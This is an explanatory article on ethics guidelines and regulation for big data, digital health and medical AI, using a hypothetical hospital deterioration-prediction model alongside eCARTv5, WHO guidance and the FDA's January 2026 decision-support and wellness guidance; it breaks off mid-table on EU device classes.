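# Ethical and regulatory guidance for big data and digital health: what it requires of AI systems

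## What are big data and digital health, and what kinds of rules apply to them?

Digital health is the use of software, connected devices and data in health care and public health. It includes electronic patient records, video consultations, fitness trackers and hospital alarm systems, with or without artificial intelligence (AI). Big data, in health, means large data sets that people analyse for purposes beyond those they were collected for. These data sets are usually linked from several sources, such as patient records, disease registries, apps and genomes. Much medical AI learns from big data and reaches patients as a digital health product. Legislators, regulators, international bodies and professional organisations have written rules for both big data and digital health, often with databases, apps or fixed software in mind.

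### Definitions

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Global strategy on digital health 2020-2025* (2021) defines digital health as the field of knowledge and practice concerned with developing and using digital technologies to improve health. The term expands on eHealth, which covered information and communications technology in health services, by adding consumers with smart devices, the Internet of things, AI, big data and robotics. WHO reissued the strategy in December 2025 with an end date of 2027, according to ICT&health's *WHO sets global direction for safe, scalable Digital Health* (2025), and WHO's *Digital health* page still uses the same definition. In *The Alignment of Real-World Evidence and Digital Health* (2021), Khosla, Feudjo Tepie and colleagues, most of them drug company employees, compared an earlier WHO definition with the European Commission's, found that neither explicitly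 mentions research, and wrote a version that does.

Big data is harder to define. Gall and Suzuki, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), say the term is often poorly defined. Most definitions list words beginning with V. The glossary to WHO's strategy lists volume, velocity, variety and veracity, and mentions storage needs from terabytes to zettabytes. The International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, lists five in its *Report of the IBC on Big Data and Health* (2017): volume, variety, velocity, validity and value. The committee did not think size was enough. A sequenced genome is an enormous file but not yet big data, while an analysis of everything available about one patient can sometimes count.

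To work out what anyone owes to patients, it helps more to ask where the data came from. In *Study on Big Data in Public Health, Telemedicine and Healthcare*, a report for the European Commission, Habl, Renner and colleagues (2016) restrict the term "big data" to data that accumulate routinely or automatically and that people can connect and reuse. They exclude data collected for a specific study. Teodorowski (2024), in *Public Involvement and Engagement in Big Data Research*, treats the ability to link data sets as the main feature, and notes that the later purpose often differs from the first one. This is called secondary use. For example, a patient may agree to a blood pressure reading for treatment and never learn that it became part of a training set ten years later.

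AI is part of both big data and digital health. *Global health and big data* (Goodman, Litewka and colleagues, 2023), written partly by WHO staff, describes data as the fuel of AI. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote and an inspector can read. Machine learning software derives its own rules from examples, which is why UNESCO's committee thought transparency was difficult to achieve there. The finished model then goes into a product, such as an app or an alarm inside the patient record. A single system can therefore fall under data protection law because of the data used to build it, and under medical device law because of what it does.

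### A running example: the ward model

Suppose a company builds software (the "ward model") to predict which patients on ordinary hospital wards are about to deteriorate. It trains the model on the records of one hospital group, Group A, and sells it to another, Group B. Many US hospitals already use similar software. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, and that the most common use was predicting inpatients' health risks or the course of their illness.

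The word "provider" has different meanings in EU AI law and in health care. In EU AI law, the "provider" is whoever builds an AI system and puts it on the market, and the hospital is a "deployer". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the two as developers and users. In ordinary speech, a health care provider is the hospital, so "the provider must keep records" could be read as a duty on either the company or the hospital. In device law, the company is the "manufacturer". Here the company is always called the *developer*, and the hospital, clinic or practice that uses the system in care is always called the *health provider*. One organisation can be both. In ONC's figures, half of hospitals used predictive AI that they had developed themselves.

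| Step | Who acts | What happens to the ward model |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Group A's clinical staff | They record vital signs, test results and notes in order to treat patients |
| Training | The developer, with access that Group A grants | It fits a model to past admissions whose outcome is known |
| Testing | The developer | It runs the model on admissions left out of the training, preferably from other hospitals |
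| Sale | The developer and Group B's management | The developer obtains any authorisation that the law demands, and Group B buys a licence |
| Local installation | Group B's IT staff and clinical leaders, with the developer | They connect the model to Group B's records, set the alarm threshold and may first run it silently |
| Use | Group B's nurses and doctors | They see the score and decide whether to act on it |
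| Update | The developer, then Group B | The developer changes or retrains the model, and Group B installs the new version |

A real product has gone through most of these steps in public. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for ward patients that AgileMD sells. The University of Chicago's Polsky Center (2024) reported that business students and physician-researchers at the university founded the company, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the product for marketing in June 2024.

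The team trained eCARTv5 on 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals between 2006 and 2022. The hospitals belonged to three health systems, whereas the imaginary ward model has only one. Every ethics board involved waived study-specific consent. The model uses 97 variables, such as respiratory rate, blood pressure, age and nursing notes, to estimate the chance that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors of those before it.

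eCARTv5 was tested at 21 other hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. The main measure was the AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case that deteriorated above one that did not; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 1,769,461 past admissions, eCARTv5 reached 0.834, against 0.766 for the National Early Warning Score, a common bedside tally. In a live test on another 205,946 admissions, it reached 0.828. These are good results, but at the high-risk threshold only about one score in seven was followed by deterioration within the next day, and the threshold caught 39% of the cases.

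The averages also hide differences between buyers. On past admissions, the AUROC was 0.872 in one of the three test systems and 0.807 in another. The lower-scoring system had more gaps in its respiratory rate trends, and the highest respiratory rate of the past day was the model's most important variable. Churpek and colleagues do not show that the gaps caused the lower score, but Group B would want to know whether its own wards have similar gaps. After installation, scores computed live did slightly worse than scores the team later recalculated for the same admissions (0.817 against 0.825), possibly because staff had since corrected values or backdated vital signs.

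Use and updates are less well documented. Churpek and colleagues say that accurate ranking may not help anyone, because clinicians also have to respond to the alarm and the harm has to be preventable. eCARTv5 replaced eCARTv2, a simpler statistical model from 2014. A hospital that moves from one to the other keeps the brand name but gets a different method, training data and alarms.

### Five kinds of instrument

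In 2017, UNESCO's committee found no law written specifically for big data, but it found many general laws that applied and two approaches to regulation. The European approach treats privacy as a fundamental right and applies broad rules to all uses of personal data. The United States regulates by sector, so the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers a hospital's records, but no law covers some uses that fall between sectors. A large body of documents with less legal force, or none, has developed around these laws. These documents come in five kinds, all of which could apply to the ward model.

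A law binds those it names, and the state can punish them for breaking it. The most important example here is the EU's AI Act, which applies to developers, health providers, importers and distributors, according to the law firm Cooley. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaches of most duties of developers and health providers. Each member state decides to what extent public bodies, including many European hospitals, can be fined.

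Regulators' guidance explains how an authority reads the law that it enforces. It creates no new duties, and nobody can be fined for departing from the guidance alone, but the regulator may find that a developer who ignores it has broken the law itself. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has published guidance on when software or an app counts as a medical device. Khosla and colleagues observe that it leaves out the collection and storage of data, because those fall under data protection law and are not the MHRA's responsibility. Following this guidance would therefore not tell Group B's lawyers whether Group A's patients had agreed to anything.

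Ethics guidelines are not legally binding. WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health sets out six principles for governments, programmers, companies and civil society, but they face only criticism if they ignore it. Goodman and colleagues support the guidance but concede that principles alone do not guide anyone, and they call for legislation to require testing and evaluation. Guidelines can still shape national law, as UNESCO says the World Medical Association's declarations of Helsinki, on medical research, and Taipei, on health databases, have done.

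Technical and reporting standards are narrower. A technical standard specifies how something works. For example, the live test of eCARTv5 drew its data through Health Level Seven version 2, a common format for messages between hospital systems. Software that departs from such a format may fail to connect. A reporting standard, or reporting guideline, specifies what a published study has to describe. The relevant one for the ward model is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of prediction models. Authors have to follow it only where a journal or funder requires it, and the consequence of not doing so is a returned manuscript. Contracts and laws can make either kind of standard compulsory by referring to it.

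Professional and accreditation guidance comes from the bodies that judge clinicians and hospitals. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance was voluntary when it appeared, but it carries weight because the Joint Commission may later make it part of its accreditation standards. A hospital that fails those standards can lose its accreditation, and with it the usual way of showing that it qualifies for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people.

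### "Must", "should" and enforcement discretion

"Must", or "shall" in the text of EU regulations, marks a binding rule, while "should" marks a recommendation. The FDA explains in a notice at the front of its guidance documents that "should" means the agency suggests something but does not require it, and that a developer may take another route that satisfies the law. The same guidance can contain a binding "must" where it repeats a statute. WHO guidance recommends that technology companies "should be required" to make their services work with other systems. This is advice to governments about what law to pass, and it creates no new duty for companies.

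Enforcement discretion means that a regulator announces it does not intend to apply a binding rule to some class of products, even though the rule may cover them. The FDA has done this since 2013 for certain low-risk health apps, including some that help people manage a diagnosed illness without suggesting a specific treatment. Developers can sell these apps without applying to the agency. But the law has not changed, and the agency can change its policy without Congress, so neither "regulated" nor "exempt" describes these apps accurately.

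### Four demands, as a patient might put them

Nearly all these documents make some version of four demands:

- Consent: did anyone ask me before they used my records to build this, or before they used it on me?
- Transparency: can I, or my doctor, find out that software is scoring me, what went into it and how often it is wrong?
- Accountability: if it fails and I come to harm, who has to answer for it?
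- Evaluation: how does anyone know that it works, for patients like me, in this hospital, this year?

The ward model involves at least two groups of patients. Those in Group A supplied data, but the model may never score them. Those in Group B are affected by its alarms, or by the lack of them, and may have supplied no data. A waiver of consent from an ethics board, such as the one the eCARTv5 team obtained, settles whether researchers may use Group A's records, but not what Group B patients should be told at the bedside.

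In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI. Two thirds named a special committee or task force, 60% named heads of departments and 41% named IT staff. The survey report compares this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. A patient who wanted an answer might see it less favourably, because they might have to contact several offices.

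## Which guidelines have been published, and what do reviews of them find?

Ethics guidelines for health data and medical software appeared in three overlapping waves. The documents of 2016 and 2017 deal mainly with data, those from 2019 with digital health, and those from 2021 with AI. None is binding, but several come from bodies that ethics committees, doctors and ministries already look to for advice.

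### Guidance on health data

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which WHO and UNESCO founded in 1949, published a new edition of its research ethics guidelines in 2016. The new edition extends their scope from biomedical research to health-related research in general, and one of its 25 guidelines concerns the collection, storage and use of data. In October 2016 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Taipei on health databases and biobanks, a revision of a 2002 text. The declaration covers secondary uses of patients' data and samples, such as training the ward model on Group A's records.

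The OECD and UNESCO wrote mainly for governments. In December 2016, the OECD's Council recommended that each country set up a national framework for health data, with public consultation, a procedure for approving requests, and safeguards against misuse. OECD recommendations have no legal force, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment. The 2017 report by UNESCO's bioethics committee carries less weight because it is expert advice, not a text that member states adopted.

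Ethics committees usually had to apply this guidance to particular projects. In *Considerations for ethics review of big data health research*, Ienca, Ferretti and colleagues (2018) reviewed the academic literature available to these committees. They searched five databases and kept 263 of the 1,093 publications they found. These were articles, book chapters and conference papers, so the review describes the debate around the guidelines, not the guidelines themselves. Privacy and confidentiality came up 146 times, informed consent 49 times, and fairness and justice 34 times. Only 13% of the publications made specific recommendations for ethics committees, and just five of those drew on empirical research. A committee reviewing the ward model would have found little in this literature about what to ask the developer.

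### Guidance on digital health

In 2019 WHO published ten recommendations on digital interventions for health systems, including telemedicine, messages to patients and mobile decision support for health workers. WHO's experts reviewed the evidence for each intervention and advised health ministries on when to use it, so the guideline is more about what works than about ethics. According to Goodman and colleagues, the World Health Assembly adopted the global strategy on digital health in 2020 after more than two years of consultation. One of the strategy's four objectives is to strengthen governance.

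Specialist societies also began to advise their members. *From implicit assumptions to explicit ethics* (Drexler, Richter and colleagues, 2026) examines five documents from three rheumatology societies. The European society, EULAR, issued advice on self-management apps in 2019 and on remote care in 2022. The American College of Rheumatology published position statements on AI in 2023 and telemedicine in 2024, and the Asia-Pacific society made recommendations on telemedicine in 2022. All five are for rheumatologists, and EULAR's advice on apps is also for technical partners.

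None of the five documents defines its ethical terms or invokes an ethical theory. EULAR's advice on apps, for example, lists user privacy and safety as criteria but does not explain what privacy means when a third party runs the app. The missing definitions seem more serious than the missing theories. A rheumatologist can protect a patient's data without knowing any ethical theory, but "protect privacy" is little help to one who wants to know which uses of the data it rules out. Drexler and colleagues accept that the societies may have reasoned about ethics without writing it down. Five English-language documents from one specialty are too few to judge specialist societies in general.

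WHO's *Equity across the regulation, implementation and evaluation of digital health* (2026) is a much broader review, which Public Health Wales carried out for WHO's European office. The reviewers found 154 relevant publications from 2015 to 2024, half of them academic. Only 6% dealt with regulation alone, compared with 28% for implementation and 14% for evaluation. The publications had no common vocabulary for disadvantaged groups. Ethnicity was mentioned in 63% and age in 60%, but few authors considered how these disadvantages combine. The reviewers also found many frameworks for equitable implementation, but little evidence that they change anything and no common minimum requirements.

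They found no evidence on equity in digital health tools after deployment, although developers must monitor safety and effectiveness at that stage. Because of this gap, Group B could not look up whether products like the ward model serve some of its patients worse than others, though the gap does not show that the tools are unfair.

### Guidance on AI

WHO held its first meeting on ethics, big data and AI in 2017, hosted by the University of Miami. By 2020, when WHO began to draft its guidance, researchers had already counted 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies. WHO still spent 18 months on its own, with an expert group from universities, government, industry, law and non-governmental organisations. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* came out in June 2021. Goodman and colleagues describe its six principles as the first with international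 scope specifically for AI in health. With an example of what each could mean for the ward model, they are:

- Protecting human autonomy: nurses and doctors remain free to overrule the score.
- Promoting human well-being and safety and the public interest: the developer shows that the alarms are accurate and safe enough to rely on.
- Ensuring transparency, explainability and intelligibility: Group B's staff can find out what goes into the score, in terms they understand.
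- Fostering responsibility and accountability: someone answers for a missed deterioration, and the patient can seek redress.
- Ensuring inclusiveness and equity: the model works for patients of every age, sex and ethnic group, including those whom Group A rarely treats.
- Promoting AI that is responsive and sustainable: Group B keeps checking the model in use, and considers its effects on jobs and the environment.

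The principles leave hard choices open. A lower alarm threshold would catch more of Group B's deteriorating patients but also send nurses to more patients who are fine, and one could argue for either setting on grounds of safety. In the full guidance, WHO's experts also asked whether to use AI at all, and they warned of "data colonialism", in which institutions in rich countries collect data from poorer countries with weaker data protection laws. A focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, approved a version of the text, titled *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, in June 2022.

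WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* followed in October 2023. It covers six areas: documentation and transparency, risk management, intended use and validation, data quality, privacy, and collaboration between the parties. It offers guidance to regulators but is not itself regulation. In the same year, the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's medical research body, issued ethical guidelines for AI in biomedical research and health care. Most of their ten principles overlap with WHO's, but ICMR has separate principles for data quality and validity.

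In response to the spread of chatbots, WHO published further guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024). It covers large multi-modal models, which are generative AI models that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. The laboratory magazine MLO, in *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, counted over 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and health providers. There may be a later edition, since BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* refers to "2025 guidance" on generative AI.

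The newest documents focus more on procedure. In September 2026 WHO announced a report on the ethics review of AI-related health research, a task for which Ienca and colleagues had found little practical advice eight years earlier. It makes recommendations to researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers, according to WHO (2026). WHO and the OECD also developed a tool to help governments and others assess new health technologies and choose how to govern them. WHO's *Launch of TArGET Health* (2026) gave 10 November 2026 as its release date. Another WHO paper covers officials' use of AI to make health policy. It recommends an impact assessment before deployment and human verification afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *WHO outlines opportunities and risks of AI in health policy*.

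The World Medical Association also has a statement on AI in medical care. The table below lists the main documents of all three waves.

| Document | Issuer and date | Main addressees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for health-related research involving humans | CIOMS, 2016 | Researchers, sponsors, ethics committees | Research ethics guidance |
| Declaration of Taipei | World Medical Association, 2002, revised 2016 | Doctors | Professional ethics |
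| Recommendation on health data governance | OECD, 2016 | Governments | Political commitment |
| Report on big data and health | UNESCO's bioethics committee, 2017 | UNESCO and its member states | Expert advice |
| Recommendations on digital interventions | WHO, 2019 | Health ministries | Evidence-based guideline |
| Advice on apps and on remote care | EULAR, 2019 and 2022 | Rheumatologists | Specialist society's advice |
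| Ethics and governance of AI for health | WHO, 2021 | Governments, developers, civil society | Ethics guidance |
| Regulatory considerations on AI for health | WHO, 2023 | Regulators and governments | Considerations for rule-making |
| Ethical guidelines for AI | ICMR, 2023 | Developers, researchers, clinicians, ethics committees | National ethics guidance |
| Guidance on large multi-modal models | WHO, 2024 | Governments, technology companies, health providers | Ethics guidance |
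| Ethics review of AI-related health research | WHO, 2026 | Researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders | Recommendations |

### Quality, audience and coverage

*Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scored 36 documents published between 2019 and 2022 using AGREE II, a tool for appraising clinical guidelines. Assessors rated 23 items from 1 to 7, on matters such as who took part, how rigorously the drafters worked and whether they were editorially independent. The documents averaged 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, and ranged from 2.2 to 5.5. On average, they met 49.4% of RIGHT, a checklist of what a guideline should report about itself.

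These scores measure how the drafters worked and how fully they described their process, so a document can score well and still give vague advice. Only five of the 36 documents concerned ethics and governance, while 14 dealt with handling data, often labelling medical images. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the ethics documents in particular.

Wang and colleagues searched four Chinese databases and three international ones, and 19 of their 36 documents came from Asia, mostly China. An English-only search would probably have missed many of these. Most reviewers in this field search only in English, or in English and one or more other European languages, so guidance they report as missing may exist in languages they didn't search.

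Other reviewers read the texts more closely. Arbelaez Ossa, Milford and colleagues (2024), in *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, screened 179 titles and selected eight health AI guidelines from influential institutions. These include WHO's guidance, the longest at 114 pages, an OECD discussion paper, three UK government documents, and one document each from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The eighth is a two-page list of principles for machine learning in medical devices, which the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA issued jointly in 2021.

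The eight guidelines share no standard definition of AI and often leave unclear who has to do what. The Emirates' policy calls for verifiable and explainable AI but does not say who should ensure it. The three device regulators mention a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in or checks what the software does, but do not specify which person. At Group B, this could be the nurse who sees the alarm, the doctor on call or the committee that chose the threshold. Singapore's guidelines address "implementers", who may be clinicians or whole institutions. Only WHO explained that it drew its principles from bioethics and human rights, and two of the UK documents refer to that explanation.

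Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues also argue that the guidelines present AI as unavoidable and desirable. They contrast this with drug regulation, where companies have to provide evidence of benefit and safety. The comparison is fair for the eight documents they reviewed, although WHO does question whether to use AI at all. But the method is interpretive, and another team might consider it normal for guidelines on using AI to assume that people will use it. The search ended in August 2022, before WHO's regulatory considerations and the ICMR guidelines appeared.

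*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Crossnohere, Elsaid and colleagues, 2022) is the best source for coverage. It reviews 14 frameworks, of which six give general advice and eight are checklists for reporting studies. All 14 appeared in journals, and none is among the eight that Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues chose for their own review of AI guidelines in health care.

Crossnohere and colleagues sorted the content into five themes and checked whether the frameworks covered each theme at each stage of a product's life. All the frameworks cover transparency, reproducibility, ethics and effectiveness, but only half cover engagement with patients and other users. They give the most attention to development and the least to surveillance, the stage when the product is in use. Only four cover transparency at that stage. The ward model's developer would find plenty of advice on training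 and testing, but Group B would find little on what to do in the third year after installation. The frameworks are also generally based on expert consensus rather than evidence that following them improves care.

### Do researchers use the guidance?

*The evolving literature on the ethics of artificial intelligence for healthcare* (Wang, Federman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 309 English-language publications from 2020 to 2024. Bias came up in 62.5% of them and transparency in 55.0%, but only 8.1% discussed disclosing results to patients, including AI's role in them.

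These percentages show what authors chose to write about, not what a principle requires. One author might call on developers to publish details of their training data, and another might call on doctors to explain a risk score at the bedside. Both would count under transparency, although the first demand falls on the ward model's developer and the second on Group B. Many authors can therefore endorse the same principle while disagreeing completely about who must do what.

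In *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) searched 673 English-language publications on hospital AI for keywords linked to each of WHO's principles, then judged whether each principle was discussed briefly or in depth. For example, describing a method for reducing bias counted as in-depth discussion, but merely calling equity important did not.

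| WHO principle | Publications that discuss it in depth |
|---|---|
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% |
| Transparency and explainability | 45% |
| Autonomy | 42% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% |
| Well-being and safety | 26% |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | 6% |

Publications discussed an average of 2.0 principles in depth both before and after WHO's 2021 guidance, but this comparison cannot show whether the guidance had an effect. Ihaddouchen and colleagues included only publications that touched on at least one of the principles. If WHO had persuaded authors who used to ignore ethics to take up a single principle, the average would not have risen and might even have fallen. The team also did not require authors to cite WHO, and similar principles were in circulation long before 2021.

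Of the 673 publications in the review, 44 described the development of a specific application. Three of these discussed accountability in depth and five discussed well-being and safety. Only one team had tested its model in real time, and none had put a model into clinical use. The review therefore covers a lot of commentary but very little of the software that hospitals were already running. Andreas Reis, who helped lead WHO's work on the 2021 guidance, co-wrote the review, so its unfavorable findings are not the work of hostile outsiders.

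Reviews of this literature also go out of date quickly. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (2025) covers 243 articles, but its search ended in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT launched.

The most direct evidence on whether studies use these guidelines comes from remote patient monitoring, in which patients report symptoms or measurements from home and clinicians respond. *Considering ethical issues in evaluation studies on remote patient monitoring* (Wienands, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) examined 161 evaluation studies in cancer and cardiovascular disease, published in English or German between 2014 and August 2024. It found none that referred to an ethics framework specific to digital health. About 30 cited the Declaration of Helsinki or Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running clinical trials. Seven used a reporting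 guideline for digital health trials.

This is evidence about digital health more than about AI, since only three of the studies explicitly reported an AI component. Some researchers may have read a framework without citing it, but forgetfulness is unlikely to explain why none of the 161 studies cited one. Wienands and colleagues note that the standard guides to evaluating digital health, including WHO's, give little explicit advice on including ethics in a study, while ethics frameworks rarely explain how to fit them into standard research methods. Habit and enforcement probably matter too, since ethics committees and journals commonly ask researchers about the Declaration of Helsinki, but journals are unlikely to return a paper because the researcher skipped WHO's AI principles.

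Researchers may address ethical issues even when the citation is missing. All 161 studies raised issues that the reviewers considered ethically relevant, although the word "ethic" did not appear in any form in 29.8% of them. One team, for instance, wrote about older cancer patients excluded by digital tools and recommended a more inclusive design without calling this an ethical matter, so a keyword search would have missed the study's ethical content.

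## Which health AI falls under medical device and AI law?

Ethics guidance can apply to any health AI, but most binding duties depend on how the law classifies a product. If the ward model is a medical device, its developer usually needs authorisation before selling it and must report serious incidents afterwards. If it is not, the developer has few duties to patients beyond those in data protection and consumer law. In the EU, whether the heaviest duties of the AI Act apply to a product also depends largely on its class under device law.

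Classification starts with what the developer says the product is for, not how the software works. EU device law defines this as the "intended purpose", based on the developer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The US term is "intended use". The same heart rate algorithm can be a fitness feature when sold to runners and a medical device when sold to cardiologists. Developers can therefore choose their words with the law in mind, but a disclaimer is little help if the product's alarms or advertising indicate a medical use.

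### Decision support in the United States

In December 2016, Congress took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. One of them is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. The exclusion covers a software function only if it meets all four criteria in the statute, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. In simpler words:

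1. The software does not take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
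4. It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The first two criteria distinguish between kinds of data. A single blood glucose result in the patient's record is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. Routine vital signs from separate encounters are generally not a pattern by themselves, but five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart monitor are.

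Software for patients or carers fails the third criterion whatever it recommends, so an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes remains a device. Whether software meets the fourth criterion depends partly on what the developer discloses. One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its use is not urgent, so the clinician has time to think. It is still a device because the developer does not adequately explain which data go into it, how independent the validation data were, or which variables drove the recommendation. Better documentation could change the program's legal status even if its code stayed the same.

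### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support without first asking for public comment. It reissued the new text with a minor correction on 29 January. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI, although the guidance barely mentions AI.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. The law firm Covington says this was hard to apply, because developers seemed to need a list even where only one option made clinical sense. The FDA still holds that a single answer fails the third criterion, but it now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This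 policy covers a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It also covers a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis for the clinician to review, but not one that analyses the scan.

Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA could have reached the same result by reading the third criterion more broadly. Enforcement discretion is easier to withdraw than a broader reading would have been. Developers also have to judge for themselves when a single option is "clinically appropriate", because the guidance does not define the phrase.

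The agency also dropped a sentence from 2022 under which any risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. It now lists several risk scores as examples of software it does not intend to regulate.

The FDA still treats software that supports urgent decisions as a medical device, but its reasoning has changed. In 2022 it said such software failed the third criterion. It now considers urgency mainly under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. Some of the agency's examples still cite both criteria. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency still counts. The new enforcement discretion does not cover urgent software either, because it applies only to products that meet the other three criteria, including the fourth.

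The FDA's argument about urgency is based on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on automated suggestions. Because of this bias, a nurse at Group B might act on a false alarm or, when no alarm sounds, overlook a patient who is getting worse. The FDA says the bias increases when people have to act quickly, since they have less time to consider other information. That is plausible, but the agency cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, not a study of hospital staff.

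Covington does not see the new guidance as a fundamental shift towards deregulation, and it is clearly right about hospital alarms. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Their concern is justified for risk scores and likely diagnoses, which can now reach clinicians without the FDA checking whether the developer validated them properly.

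### Predicting a heart attack next year or tomorrow

The FDA's clearest example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Because the program gives one specific output, it fails the third criterion and is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.

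If the developer changes the program to predict an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it, even if the inputs are the same. Faruq and Deoras explain that this version fails the fourth criterion. A doctor who sees a raised long-term risk can look up the evidence, order more tests and discuss treatment at the next appointment, but one who learns that a patient may have a heart attack tonight will probably act on the score before doing any of that.

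The original program would fail the first two criteria if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. This could be a problem for machine learning in general, because a model may find useful predictors that no textbook or guideline mentions. Covington notes that the FDA does not address tools that rely on novel data or emerging evidence.

Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear where the line between long-term and imminent risk falls. Another pair of examples clarifies this only slightly. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it will regulate one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action. A developer whose model predicts readmission within 30 days has no example to rely on. Whether the clinician has to act at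 once probably matters more than the number of days. For instance, the FDA regards a program as a device that supports urgent decisions if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar data, and it gives no time frame for that prediction.

The ward model is much easier to classify. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs that a patient is deteriorating and alerts a clinician, and an alarm for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis. The ward model would be a device for at least two reasons: it raises an alarm instead of offering options, and it supports an urgent decision. If it analyses frequent readings as a trend, it also fails the first criterion. The developer could limit it to vital signs that nurses take on their rounds, but the decision would still be urgent.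 The FDA treated eCARTv5 as a device too.

### Wellness products

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, covers products that people mostly buy for themselves. Under the 2016 statute, software for a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to disease. The FDA also does not intend to examine whether other low-risk wellness products are devices, or to enforce device rules if they are. Claims for these products may refer to a disease only in limited ways, for example by saying that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. To qualify, a product must not pierce the skin, be implanted or use risky technology such as lasers.

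The new guidance extends this policy to sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin. The developer must intend the numbers solely for wellness and must not offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device or as a guide to medical treatment. If the numbers resemble those that clinicians use, the developer must have validated them. A wristband that shows sleep quality, pulse and validated blood pressure values can qualify, but a glucose patch with tiny needles can't, even if its label tells people with diabetes not to use it.

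A wellness product may also tell its user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but the notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers, who will learn that they should see a doctor but not why. They also find it hard to reconcile clinically validated values with a ban on clinical thresholds.

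This is a bigger change than the one for decision support. The FDA had sent WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, a warning letter saying that a blood pressure estimate was inherently associated with diagnosing disease. The new policy largely abandons that position. But the FDA states that a product's falling under the policy does not show that the product is safe or effective. If the ward model's developer also sold a wristband to discharged patients, the wristband could show them their sleep and pulse as fitness information without the developer going to the FDA. The developer would need to treat the wristband as a device as soon as it promised that the wristband would detect complications.

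### Software under EU device law

The EU has no exclusion that matches the four US criteria. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software that the developer intends for a medical purpose, including prediction, but not software for lifestyle and well-being. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017, under the older device directive, that a program that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and contraindications is a medical device. The FDA lists the same kind of program as decision support that is not a device, provided clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations.

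The regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Most software falls under Rule 11, which looks at what could happen if the information is wrong:

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
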